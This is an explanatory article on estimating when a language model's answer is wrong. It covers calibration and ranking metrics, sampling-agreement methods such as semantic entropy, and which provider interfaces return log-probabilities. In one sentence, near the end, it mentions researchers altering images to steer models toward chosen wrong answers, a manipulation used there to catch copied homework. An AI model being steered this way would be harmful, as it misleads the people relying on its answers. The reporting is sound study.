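# Predicting when an AI model will be wrong with text-only, log-probability or full access

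## The prediction task and the three levels of access

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution that it computes from all the text so far. People use these models to answer questions, and the wrong answers often read as fluently as the right ones. Correctness prediction means estimating the probability that a model's answer to a particular question is right. A clinic might use these estimates to decide which answers a doctor has to check.

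How well someone can predict when a model will be wrong depends partly on what the model's owner lets them see. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines can read every number it computes. Customers of a commercial service get text and sometimes token probabilities, so they cannot use a method that needs the model's internal numbers.

### The task

Every version of the task has a question, a model's answer, a label (right or wrong) and a score that should be higher when the answer is right. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) treats the task as classification. Its predictor receives the question, the answer and whatever the model computed while answering, and outputs whether the answer matches a reference. The predictor does not receive the reference, which is used only to make the labels. Much of the literature uses the name "uncertainty quantification" and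 reverses the score, so that a high value marks a doubtful answer, as in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025). Flipping the sign makes the two conventions equivalent.

The correctness labels are less reliable than they appear. Exact matching against a reference answer marks a correct paraphrase as wrong. A second language model can grade paraphrases, but as Kang and colleagues note, it has its own biases, and a predictor that shares them will look better than it is.

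A predictor can judge whether a model will be wrong before or after the model answers. Beforehand it has only the question, which is enough for someone who wants to send hard questions elsewhere without generating an answer first. Afterwards it can also read the answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, measured the difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, by training a language model to predict whether answers were right and varying what it could read. Adding the chosen option to the question raised the predictor's accuracy by 4 percentage points when it was trained on one model's results, and by 7 when it was trained on eight models' results. Adding the full wording of the response raised accuracy further. Some of this gain has little to do with the model under test, because a predictor that sees the answer can check it against its own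 knowledge of the subject.

Not every model shows this gain. Liu and colleagues also asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, with and without an answer in front of them. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Qwen 2.5 7B's ratings sorted right answers from wrong ones with 64% accuracy before it answered and 73% after. For LLaMA 2 13B, accuracy was 61% before and 60% after.

A predictor can also be applied partway through a response, after the model has started to reason but before it has settled on an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested this in 2026 with a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's activations) applied 48 tokens into the reasoning. Given one response that would end right and one that would end wrong, the probe scored the first higher about 76% of the time. The test covered 412 responses, of which only 45 ended wrong.

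In repeated sampling, a user might ask the same question twenty times and measure how much the answers vary. This gives one score for the question, so all twenty answers get the same score, even those that contradict each other. Kang and colleagues therefore separate scores for a question from scores for a question together with one answer.

### Ranking, calibration and coverage

The 76% above is an AUROC, the usual measure of ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

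For example, a model might give ten answers, seven right and three wrong, with confidences running from 0.99 down to 0.90 in steps of 0.01. The wrong answers rank fifth, ninth and tenth. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. The wrong answer in fifth place ranks above three right ones, and in the other 18 pairs the right answer ranks higher. The AUROC is therefore 18/21, or 0.86.

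As a ranking this is good. As probabilities the numbers are poor, because they average 0.945 and only 70% of the answers are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures that kind of gap. The user sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between the share right and the mean confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin m by its number of answers nₘ out of N:

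ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |share rightₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

With ten bins of equal width, all ten answers fall into the top bin, and the calibration error is |0.70 − 0.945| = 0.245. Subtracting 0.245 from every confidence doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.86, while the calibration error drops to 0.075. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.70 reduces the calibration error to zero but no longer ranks the answers.

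| Confidence given to the ten answers | AUROC | ECE, ten bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 down to 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.245 | 0.256 |
| The same, each lowered by 0.245 | 0.86 | 0.075 | 0.196 |
| 0.70 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.210 |

The Brier score in the last column is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and both bad ranking and bad calibration raise it. ECE also depends on how the confidences are binned. With one bin instead of ten, the lowered confidences in the middle row would have an ECE of exactly zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note this dependence in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and add that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

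Real scores can also separate right from wrong answers well while being poorly calibrated. Xiao and colleagues report a case from Spider, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. They scored the answers of Llama 3.1 8B with P(True), the probability a language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The AUROC was 0.891 and the calibration error was 0.352. Taken at face value, these scores would have given a badly wrong estimate of the error rate, but they would have worked quite well for choosing which answers to check.

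Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking if some graded answers are available. When Xiao and colleagues moved one of their predictors from MMLU to TriviaQA, its calibration error was 0.105. Refitting the scale on 5% of the new data lowered the error to 0.031. The AUROC stayed at 0.896, since stretching or shifting the scale cannot improve the ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so outsiders will mostly have to check calibration themselves.

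A risk-coverage curve shows how discarding the least confident answers changes the error rate. Coverage is the share of questions that still get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example, the risk is 0 when only the four most confident answers are kept, 1/5 at 50% coverage, 1/8 at 80% and 3/10 at full coverage. For a finite set of answers, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the area under the curve as the average of the risks at each step, which is 0.116 here. A lower area is better, and the same answers would give 0.065 if ordered perfectly and about 0.30 if ordered at random.

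An error rate is hard to interpret without the coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and a bold one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the bold model might also get 99% right on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. The paper therefore compares methods at equal coverage.

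Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that published AUROCs for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when the AUROC was 0.95 or higher. The AUROC in the ten-answer example would be at the top of the published range, but using it to filter out errors would still mean discarding many right answers.

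Ten answers are only enough to illustrate the arithmetic. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), even the 164 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were too few to rank the methods. The uncertainty intervals were about eight times as wide as those for 10,541 answers from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set.

### From activations to text

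Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and the model is about to write the first token of its answer. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, each of which produces new vectors of numbers, the activations. The model multiplies the last layer's vector, h, by a fixed matrix W and so gets a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary: z = Wh. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

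pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If the logits are 4 for "Canberra", 2 for "Sydney" and 1 for "Melbourne", and every other token has negligible probability, then the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

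The output text contains less information than h. A user who gets only text sees "Canberra". A user who gets log-probabilities also sees −0.17 for "Canberra" and perhaps −2.17 for "Sydney", and so learns that the model gave another answer a meaningful probability. A user with full access can also read h and the vectors from all earlier layers.

Log-probability access can reveal some information about a model's activations. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the complete token probabilities encode the final vector h, up to a linear transformation. Because the vocabulary is much larger than h, the probabilities of roughly as many tokens as h has entries are enough. An interface that returns a handful of alternatives provides far too few, and even the complete probabilities do not expose the earlier layers.

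Text-only users can recover some of the missing probability information by asking the same question repeatedly. A hundred draws from the distribution above would give "Canberra" about 84 times and "Sydney" about 11. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) use this kind of sampling in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* when an interface does not provide probabilities.

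### Three levels of access

Authors disagree on what to call these levels of access. Sam and colleagues describe their method as "completely black-box", although its standard form reads the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens (top-k probabilities). *UQLM*, a software toolkit (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), classes methods that read token probabilities as white-box. So does *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which has only two levels. Kang and colleagues have three levels and put token probabilities in the middle one, gray-box. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), grey-box access can also include hidden activations. One survey classes P(True) as black-box and the other classes it as white-box. Readers who want to know whether they can use a method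 therefore have to check its inputs rather than its label.

Names that describe the inputs avoid most of this:

- **Text-only access**: the user sends prompts and gets back text.
- **Log-probability access**: the interface also returns the logarithm of the probability of each output token, often with a few alternatives.
- **White-box access**: the user can read the activations and usually the weights, as with a downloaded model.

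Each level includes the signals of the levels above it in the table.

| Access | Signals before an answer exists | Signals once there is an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | The model's stated confidence that it can answer; an estimate from its past results on similar questions | Stated confidence in the answer; hedging; agreement among repeated answers; a second model's verdict |
| Log-probability | Probability of "yes" to "will you get this right?" | Log-probabilities of the answer's tokens; spread over the returned alternatives; P(True); semantic entropy (the spread of repeated answers after grouping by meaning) with probability weights |
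| White-box | Activations while the model reads the question | Activations and attention weights while it writes; logits for the full vocabulary |

Semantic entropy also has a text-only version, which counts the answers in each group instead of adding up their probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues therefore list it in both their categories.

What a user can learn at a given level of access also depends on settings such as temperature and the number of samples. In the Canberra example, T = 0.5 raises the leading answer's probability to 0.98 and T = 2 lowers it to 0.63, so agreement among repeated answers changes although the logits are the same. At T = 0 the model always takes the top token, so repeating the question reveals almost nothing. Agreement among five answers can take only a few values, and questions on which all five agree cannot be ranked against each other. *How Uncertainty Estimation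 Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this coarseness as one reason for judging such scores by AUROC.

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that a text classifier that read the whole reasoning trace separated right from wrong answers well, though its calibration was weaker. This method can't be used when the provider hides the trace.

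Finally, the model has to stay the same. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a fixed version even after an update replaces it, so that others can repeat their tests. Correctness prediction also needs a fixed version, because thresholds and calibration fits are based on that version's past answers. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, a threshold that held errors to 5% last month may no longer do so, and the user can find out only by grading new answers.

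## Checking what a model's interface returns

Before choosing a method, a user has to check what the provider's interface returns, which takes a few minutes. Most users reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets a program send prompts and receive answers. A provider may return log-probabilities for one model but not for its successor released a week later, or for free text but not for answers in a fixed format. Some interfaces accept a request for log-probabilities and answer normally but leave the values out, so a user who skips the check may collect thousands of answers before noticing.

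### From the documentation to a test request

The documentation has to match the exact model and settings of the study. OpenAI's *Shared*, a general reference page for programmers, lists seven levels of reasoning effort (how much a model reasons before it answers), from "none" to "max", and warns that some models support only some of them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the guide to that model family, requires users to remove the log-probability fields from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have a "none" level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so under this rule those two return no log-probabilities at any setting. Terra's default is "medium", so a user who wants log-probabilities from it has to set the effort to "none".

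The user then sends a test request with every setting the study will use, including the output format, because these settings can affect whether the interface returns log-probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels sent GPT-5.1 the same short prompt twice, once as a plain request and once with Structured Outputs, a feature that forces the answer into a fixed format. The plain request returned nine log-probabilities, while the structured one returned an empty list. The older GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities even with Structured Outputs on.

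Field names are another source of error. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface has a field called `logprobs`, while in the newer Responses interface the user adds an entry to a list called `include`. A separate field in the Responses interface, `top_logprobs`, sets the number of alternatives. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one participant tried combinations of these settings on four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Requests with `top_logprobs` alone succeeded on all four, but the models returned log-probabilities only when the request had the `include` entry.

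Finally, the user checks that the numbers are plausible. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example from Google's interface, in which a model labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. The log-probabilities are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". Taking exponentials gives probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which add up to 0.99. These values are plausible because no log-probability is above zero and the probabilities at one position add up to no more than 1. The user should also check that the returned tokens join up into the answer and that the number of alternatives matches the request. It helps to test one easy question and one whose answer the model can only guess, such as the result of a coin toss. If both answers come back with a log-probability of exactly 0, the field probably holds a placeholder.

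### Why a successful response proves little

Web servers return a status code with every response. A code of 200 means that the server handled the request successfully, but not that it used every field. Some interfaces reject a field they don't support. For example, when Google's interface stopped returning log-probabilities for two Gemini models, users got error 400 and a message that the model did not support log-probabilities, so they could tell that the request had failed.

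Anthropic's compatibility layer lets developers use Claude models in programs written for OpenAI's interface by changing little more than the web address, the key and the model name. Anthropic warns in *OpenAI SDK compatibility* that most unsupported fields are "silently ignored". These include `logprobs`, `top_logprobs`, `logit_bias` (which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens) and `seed` (which is meant to make random sampling repeatable). The number of answers per request, `n`, must be 1, so a user who wants twenty answers has to send twenty requests. A script that reads log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 could therefore run on Claude without an error and without collecting any log-probabilities.

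Many scripts score an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens and taking the exponential of the sum. If the interface returns an empty list for every answer, each sum is 0 and exp(0) is 1, so a script that does not check for missing values records complete confidence in every answer. All the answers then tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the user may conclude that log-probabilities do not predict errors when the interface never returned any log-probabilities. Scripts should record a missing value as missing and stop if the list is empty.

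An ignored setting is harder to notice than an ignored output, because it leaves no empty field in the response. Anthropic's layer ignores `reasoning_effort`, so someone using that field to compare low with high effort would get the same effort setting both times. The Chinese developer DeepSeek explains in *Thinking Mode* that its models accept a temperature while reasoning, so that existing software keeps working, but that the value has no effect. DeepSeek also replaces some effort levels with others. Its V4 Pro model ran requests for "low" effort at "high", although DeepSeek planned to update this in early August 2026.

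A user can test whether an interface ignores the temperature setting by asking one question twenty times at temperature 0 and twenty times at temperature 1. The answers at 0 should be nearly identical, though commercial servers are not perfectly repeatable. If they vary as much as the answers at 1, the interface is probably ignoring the setting. The test needs a question whose answers can vary at temperature 1. Twenty draws are enough for a question like the Canberra example, because with those probabilities they would all agree only about 3% of the time at temperature 1. Programming libraries can also remove fields before a request leaves the user's machine, so the user should save the raw request along with the raw response.

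### What the providers return in late 2026

OpenAI has changed its support for log-probabilities more than once. The GPT-5 models rejected requests for them with a message that reasoning models did not support them, according to a participant in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. GPT-5.1 then returned some, although OpenAI had not announced the feature. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026, and supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). GPT-6 Sol followed on September 22 with a "none" level of effort. GPT-6.1 Sol, released seven days later, has no such level, so users who upgraded lost access to log-probabilities. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, dated November 17, does not mention log-probabilities. It is reasonable to guess that GPT-6.2 Astra has the same limits as GPT-6 Astra, but only a test request can confirm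 this.

Google promoted log-probabilities in July 2025, when Dong, who works with developers there, suggested using them to send ambiguous classifications to a person, or to accept a label only when its probability is above a threshold such as 90%. Google has since withdrawn them from newer models. J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither of Google's two interfaces returned them for those models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply on Google's developer forum was that this is "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. It gave no reason. One line on a forum is limited documentation, but it matches the error messages that other users received.

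Anthropic recommends Claude's native interface over the compatibility layer and lists PDF processing, citations, thinking and prompt caching as the features users gain, but not log-probabilities. The page does not name Claude Fable 5.2, but these are limits of the compatibility layer, so they should apply to that model too. DeepSeek's description of thinking mode does not mention log-probabilities. DeepSeek does return the model's chain of reasoning in a separate field, which a text classifier could read.

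The Decisions API, which OpenAI opened in beta on October 6 and to everyone on October 22, returns a kind of confidence value. It runs on GPT-6 Luna and handles questions with a limited set of answers. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) explains that a developer can ask for the probability that a condition is true, a choice among fixed options, or a rating on a scale. In *Release*, Willison (2026) shows that the API returned a probability of 0.0 when asked whether a picture file named "two-pelicans" contains any mammals. That figure is presumably rounded, so many answers may have the same probability. It is less clear whether a choice also comes with a probability. Box, a file-storage company, reports sending "lower-confidence cases to reviewers" when it uses the service to route documents, but does not explain where the confidence figure comes from.

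A user could give the Decisions API a question and GPT-6 Astra's answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. The result would be Luna's estimate of whether Astra is right, so it is a second-model verdict and does not measure the probabilities inside Astra. At the price Willison gives, 10 cents per million input tokens with no charge for output, checking 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about five cents. The user would still have to test the ranking and calibration of Luna's estimates on graded answers.

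This was the position at the start of December 2026:

| Model or interface | Log-probabilities | Reasoning returned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Not mentioned at release | Not mentioned at release | OpenAI, November 17, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Summary on request | OpenAI, September 3, 2026; OpenAI, undated |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No, since it has no "none" effort | Summary on request | OpenAI and OpenAI, undated |
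| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only at effort "none" | Summary on request at other levels | OpenAI and OpenAI, undated |
| Decisions API (GPT-6 Luna) | No token values in the sample output; one probability for a yes/no question | None in the sample output | Willison, October 6, 2026 |
| Gemini 3.X | No | Not stated | Reply to J_Kvt, 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes in July 2025; later reports on Gemini 2.5 conflict | Not stated | Dong, July 16, 2025; J_Kvt, 2026 |
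| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible layer | Request ignored | Hidden; summarised in the native interface | Anthropic, undated |
| DeepSeek V4, thinking mode | Not mentioned | Full, in a separate field | DeepSeek, 2026 |

None of this evidence covers Gemini 4 or xAI's Grok models, so anyone who plans to use those should rely on a test request.

### Probabilities from a model that is not reasoning

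For the GPT-6 models that still offer log-probabilities, the obvious plan is to set the effort to "none", collect the values, and use them to predict errors in a product that runs at "medium". The trouble is that the two settings produce answers in different ways. With reasoning off, the model draws an answer a straight from the question q, with probability p(a | q). With reasoning on, it first writes a chain of reasoning r and then draws the answer from p(a | q, r). Its overall chance of giving answer a is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

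p_reasoning(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

A model that has to answer "What is 17 × 24?" at once might give "408" a probability of only 0.55, even though it almost always gets 408 when it can first write out 340 + 68. A user who sends everything below 0.8 to a person would send this question, usually unnecessarily if the model can reason before it answers. A model can also make a mistake in a long chain of reasoning on a question it would have answered correctly at once, and the log-probability from the "none" setting doesn't reflect that mistake.

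A very good test result can hide this mismatch. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with reasoning off and gets 60 right, and its log-probabilities are high for those 60 and low for the other 40. The AUROC is a perfect 1. With reasoning on, the model gets 90 right, and its ten errors are split evenly between the two groups. The original log-probabilities then have an AUROC of only 0.56 for predicting which of the new answers are right, barely better than guessing. If nine of the ten errors were among the 40 questions with low log-probabilities, the AUROC would be 0.78, and the log-probabilities would still be useful. Telling these cases apart requires grading the answers the model gives with reasoning on.

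The labels therefore have to come from the setting that people will use. The user runs each question twice, once with reasoning off to get the log-probabilities and once with reasoning on to get the answer that is graded. The non-reasoning mode is in effect a surrogate model, whose probabilities stand in for those the provider withholds. This can work, but a write-up that gives only the model's name would hide the fact that the scores and the answers came from different settings. GPT-6 Astra has no non-reasoning mode, so its surrogate has to be a different model.

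### Interfaces that change during a study

An interface that returns log-probabilities when first tested may later stop doing so. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had worked until that day, were failing with error 400. A second user had the same problem and guessed that the models were about to leave preview, but then found that Gemini 2.5 had also stopped returning log-probabilities. The user J_Kvt later found Gemini 2.5 Flash working, so that loss may have been temporary or limited to some users.

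In the discussion thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, an OpenAI user reported that GPT-5.2 had returned log-probabilities until a few days earlier and now returned only server errors. Another participant could not reproduce that failure, but found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned an error whenever the request asked for two or more alternatives, while GPT-5.1 worked with up to five. By the time of a later post, GPT-5.4 could return twenty, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A method that needs the gap in log-probability between the top two tokens would have worked on some of these models and not on others, and which models supported it changed during the discussion.

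The error in these cases came with a suggestion to try again, but retrying produced the same error, so a script with no retry limit would have hung. Since September 2, 2026, OpenAI has used separate codes for temporary overload (503) and for traffic that rises too quickly (429). A script can wait and retry after those two, but it should stop and alert someone if any other error repeats a few times.

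The model behind an interface can change while the fields it returns stay the same. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had weakened their understanding of images, and recommended that affected customers rerun their evaluations. A study of image questions that began on release day and continued past the fix would have mixed two systems under one name. The name `chat-latest` is even less stable because it always points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI switched it to a new model on October 7 and again on November 24.

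The user can detect changes in what the interface returns by repeating the test request throughout the study. On the first day, the user sends a small set of fixed questions several times and records how much the values normally vary. The user then sends the same questions at the start of every batch and stops the run if a field is missing or the values fall outside that range. If log-probabilities disappear halfway through, changing the settings for the remaining questions would produce scores that are not comparable with the earlier ones. Collecting a text-only score, such as the model's stated confidence, for every question from the start is safer because one method then covers the whole study even if log-probabilities become unavailable.

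## Repeating the question and measuring agreement

Someone with text-only access can ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If a model answers "Canberra" ten times out of ten, it probably gives that answer a high probability, and such answers are right more often than answers that vary. The method needs graded answers only to calibrate the agreement scores. Its main weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

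### Voting on a short answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, raised accuracy by asking a model the same question repeatedly. The user prompts the model to reason before it answers, samples many responses at a temperature above zero, and takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. With 40 samples per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy was also higher on questions where more of the samples agreed, so Wang and colleagues suggested using the share that agree to estimate the model's uncertainty.

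They also weighted each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole response, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as with a plain count, so log-probability access would not have improved the vote.

Self-consistency works when a program can compare the final answers, such as numbers or option letters. When the answers are sentences or paragraphs, the method needs another way to decide whether two of them agree.

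### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, check a passage by comparing each of its sentences with other passages that the model writes from the same prompt. The user generates the main passage at temperature 0 and N more at temperature 1, with N = 20 in the original tests. For every sentence i and every extra passage n, a language model answers whether the passage supports the sentence. "Yes" gives xᵢₙ = 0, "no" gives 1 and anything else gives 0.5. The sentence's score is the average:

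S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢₙ

If 16 of the 20 extra passages don't support a sentence's claim about a birthplace, the sentence scores 0.8 and the birthplace is probably made up. A variant that needs less compute replaces the language model with a small classifier trained to detect whether one text contradicts another.

The test set was 238 biographies by GPT-3. People labelled the 1,908 sentences and found errors in about 73% of them. Manakul and colleagues measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing would score 0.73 here. The prompted version scored 0.93 at finding false sentences and the classifier, which takes less compute, scored 0.925, while the best score from GPT-3's own token probabilities was 0.875. Text-only access therefore beat log-probability access on this task, but it required twenty extra passages for each one checked. With four extra passages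 instead of twenty, the correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed it to catch wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that sampling again could easily have produced a different answer (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024).

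The user samples about ten answers and starts a group with the first. Each later answer is compared with one member of every existing group. It joins a group if the two answers entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Otherwise it starts a new group. The comparison includes the question, because an answer like "Canberra" makes no claim without it. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) instead uses a small classifier and groups two answers only if it gives entailment a probability above 0.5 in both directions.

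Suppose that ten answers about Australia's capital fall into groups of six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. The count-based form of semantic entropy treats each group's share of the answers as its probability:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differ. Dividing by ln 10 rescales it to between 0 and 1, which gives 0.39 for this example. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers would score 2.30 even if they all meant Canberra. To score a single answer instead of the whole question, the user can take its group's share of the ten answers, which is 0.6 for Canberra and 0.1 for Melbourne.

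*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment checks with distances between embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. Like standard semantic entropy, it uses log-probabilities, so a text-only user would have to use counts instead.

In the original experiments, Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for both entropy without grouping and a classifier trained on the models' activations. The count-based form of semantic entropy did about as well as the standard one. These were 2023 models answering in single sentences, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

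The groups depend on how strictly the entailment judge compares the answers. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly reported uncertainty. In the Canberra example, splitting the group of six into four and two would raise the entropy from 0.90 to 1.28, even though the model would be no less certain of the city.

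Long answers are harder to group because two biographies can agree on a birthplace and differ on a career. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims. For each claim, they had a language model write questions that the claim would answer, then sampled three new answers to every question. The claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies of 21 people, this score distinguished true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. A biography had about seven claims, so even one question per claim would require 21 extra answers, plus the entailment checks.

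### Counting in place of a hidden probability

Counting repeated answers can also estimate a probability that the interface does not return. If k of n independent draws give a particular answer, k/n estimates its probability p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.9 and ten draws, this is √(0.09/10), or about 0.095. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, suggest using a model's outputs to estimate token probabilities in this way when the interface hides those probabilities. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, altered the pictures in homework questions to steer Claude, Gemini and GPT models towards chosen wrong answers, and similarly repeated each question to estimate how often this worked. Their detector of copied homework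 then used a cautious lower bound on each probability instead of the estimate.

The standard error is unreliable when the estimate is near 0 or 1. Ten identical answers give an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 0, although the true probability may well be below 1. An exact 95% binomial interval avoids this problem. Its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more matches would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the value at which k or fewer would. When all n answers match, the lower limit solves pⁿ = 0.025, which gives 0.025^(1/10), or about 0.69, for ten answers.

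| Matching answers | Estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.88 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.997 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.83 to 1 |
| 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1 |

Counting matching answers works worst at probabilities near 1, where a user with strict error limits most needs precision. An answer with a probability of 0.99 will appear in all ten draws in 90% of trials, and one with a probability of 0.999 will do so in 99% of trials, so ten draws can rarely tell them apart. Raising the lower confidence limit to 0.99 takes 368 identical answers, and raising it to 0.999 takes 3,688. With log-probability access and a one-token answer, a single response would show the difference, because the log-probabilities would be −0.010 and −0.001.

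The interval assumes that the user chose the answer before counting. If the user counts whichever answer is most common, the estimate is too high on average. With two equally likely answers, the more common one makes up about 62% of ten draws on average. It is safer to generate the answer that people will see in a separate draw, and then count how many of the samples match it.

Counting identically worded answers doesn't work for longer text. If a model gives each token in a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and ten draws will almost certainly all differ. Grouping the answers by meaning makes counting possible, but the counts then estimate the probability of a meaning rather than of an exact wording.

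Entropy estimated from counts tends to be too low, because small samples tend to miss rare answers. If the true probabilities in the Canberra example were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy would be 0.90, but estimates from ten draws would average 0.78. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) notes that statisticians have known about this bias since the 1950s. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found the same bias in count-based semantic entropy at the usual sample sizes.

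*SENECA* (2026) describes a correction that starts by estimating the total probability of answers that have not yet appeared. The usual estimate is the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. In the Canberra example, that is 1/10. If all ten answers agree, the estimate is 0 and the correction changes nothing, so the correction can't distinguish 0.99 from 0.999 either.

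With reasoning models, the share of repeated runs that reach an answer has one advantage over a log-probability from a single run, because it estimates the answer's overall probability across all possible chains of reasoning.

### Agreement in reasoning models

Newer models often repeat their answers so consistently that the agreement score hardly varies. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave several models 77 questions from the US law-school admission test, five times each. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each gave the same answer all five times for 75 of the questions. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did so for only 22%. On a set of 1,037 questions, taking the majority of five answers corrected GPT-5's first answer only 18 times.

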